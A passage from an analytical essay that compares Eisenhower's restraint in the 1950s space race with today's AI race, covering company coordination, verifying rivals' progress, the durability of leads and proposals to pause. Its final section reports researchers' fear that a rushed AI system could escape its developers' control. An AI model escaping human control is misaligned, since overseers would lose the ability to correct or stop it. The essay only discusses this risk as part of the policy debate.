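In the 1950s two governments paid for the satellites and decided when to launch them, so Eisenhower could refuse to race by refusing to spend. AI companies raise their own money and compete with each other as well as with China. If the American government declined to race, the companies would still have commercial reasons to continue.

A small number of companies might also find it easier to agree than two hostile states would. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Endorsing a slower pace is easy, however, and nobody could tell from the statements whether all four would accept a delay that hurt them.

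Shares in Anthropic, the only company that announced a delay, rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors react to a delay, and they may have expected this one to be harmless or the proposed rules to help Anthropic.

### Can anyone see a rival's progress?

Nobody can photograph an AI model's abilities the way CORONA could photograph the large launch sites that Soviet missiles needed. The Bulletin's article cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a government could easily fake an advance and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that does not work. Khrushchev did much the same with his claims about mass-produced missiles.

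Released models are easier to judge than Soviet missiles were. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it, whereas the CIA could not examine an R-7. Unreleased models are harder to judge. Belfield suggests looking at what a rival needs to build them: where the advanced chips are, how much computing they do, and whether leading researchers have suddenly stopped publishing.

Chip counts have the same weakness as the early estimates of Soviet missiles, because they show how much AI a country could develop but not how much its leaders have decided to develop. Analysts can also underestimate a rival, as American officials did in the 1940s when they predicted that the first Soviet atomic bomb would come years later than it did.

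Amodei's plan to put evaluators inside AI companies would give much better information than satellites could, but only about companies that let them in. China would have to agree to something similar, and in 1955 Soviet leaders rejected Eisenhower's much milder proposal to let each country photograph the other from the air.

### Does a lead last?

The United States could catch up in missiles by building more of them. But Thiessen quotes Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, who argues that a lead in AI might never be "recoverable". If better AI helps build better AI, the leader improves faster than its rival, and the gap keeps widening. This is the strongest reason to think Eisenhower's patience would be a mistake in AI.

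So far, rivals have caught up with each new level of ability within months. Mozilla says the gap "resets every release cycle". Rivals keep up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This method leaves the follower only slightly behind. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* concludes that no single threshold gives a decisive or permanent advantage.

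Brose could still be right about the future, because the gap in ability can grow even if the gap in time stays the same. By Mozilla's figures, the length of tasks that closed models could complete doubled every 5.5 months. A 4.4-month lead therefore meant handling tasks 1.74 times as long (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). If self-improvement cut the doubling time to two months, the same lead would mean handling tasks about 4.6 times as long. But Mozilla also found that the length for open models was doubling every 3.9 months, so by this measure they were catching up in 2026.

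### The race as the danger

Eisenhower objected to racing in space because it would waste money and distort science, not because an American satellite might endanger Americans. A rushed satellite might explode on its launch pad and embarrass the government, but many AI researchers fear that a rushed AI system could escape its developers' control. If they are right, the race could harm even its winner, and the case for restraint is stronger than it was in 1957. Bauschard asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh everything else, anyone should assume that the United States will still control it.

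People who share this fear disagree about how to act on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Anthropic for staying at the front to set a good example, because this also encourages its rivals to go faster. He agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers that advantage much too short. He believes making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower work, so the United States would need an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause research first, to gain time and to show Beijing it is serious. He would have it resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

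The length of the lead matters because a delay could erase it. Gould and Bostock's delay of 126 days is longer than the 93 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the American leaders. If only American companies obeyed a 60-day rule and Chinese companies kept their pace, China might catch up. But Chinese developers who learn from American models would slow down too, and the 93 days don't measure the gap between unreleased models.
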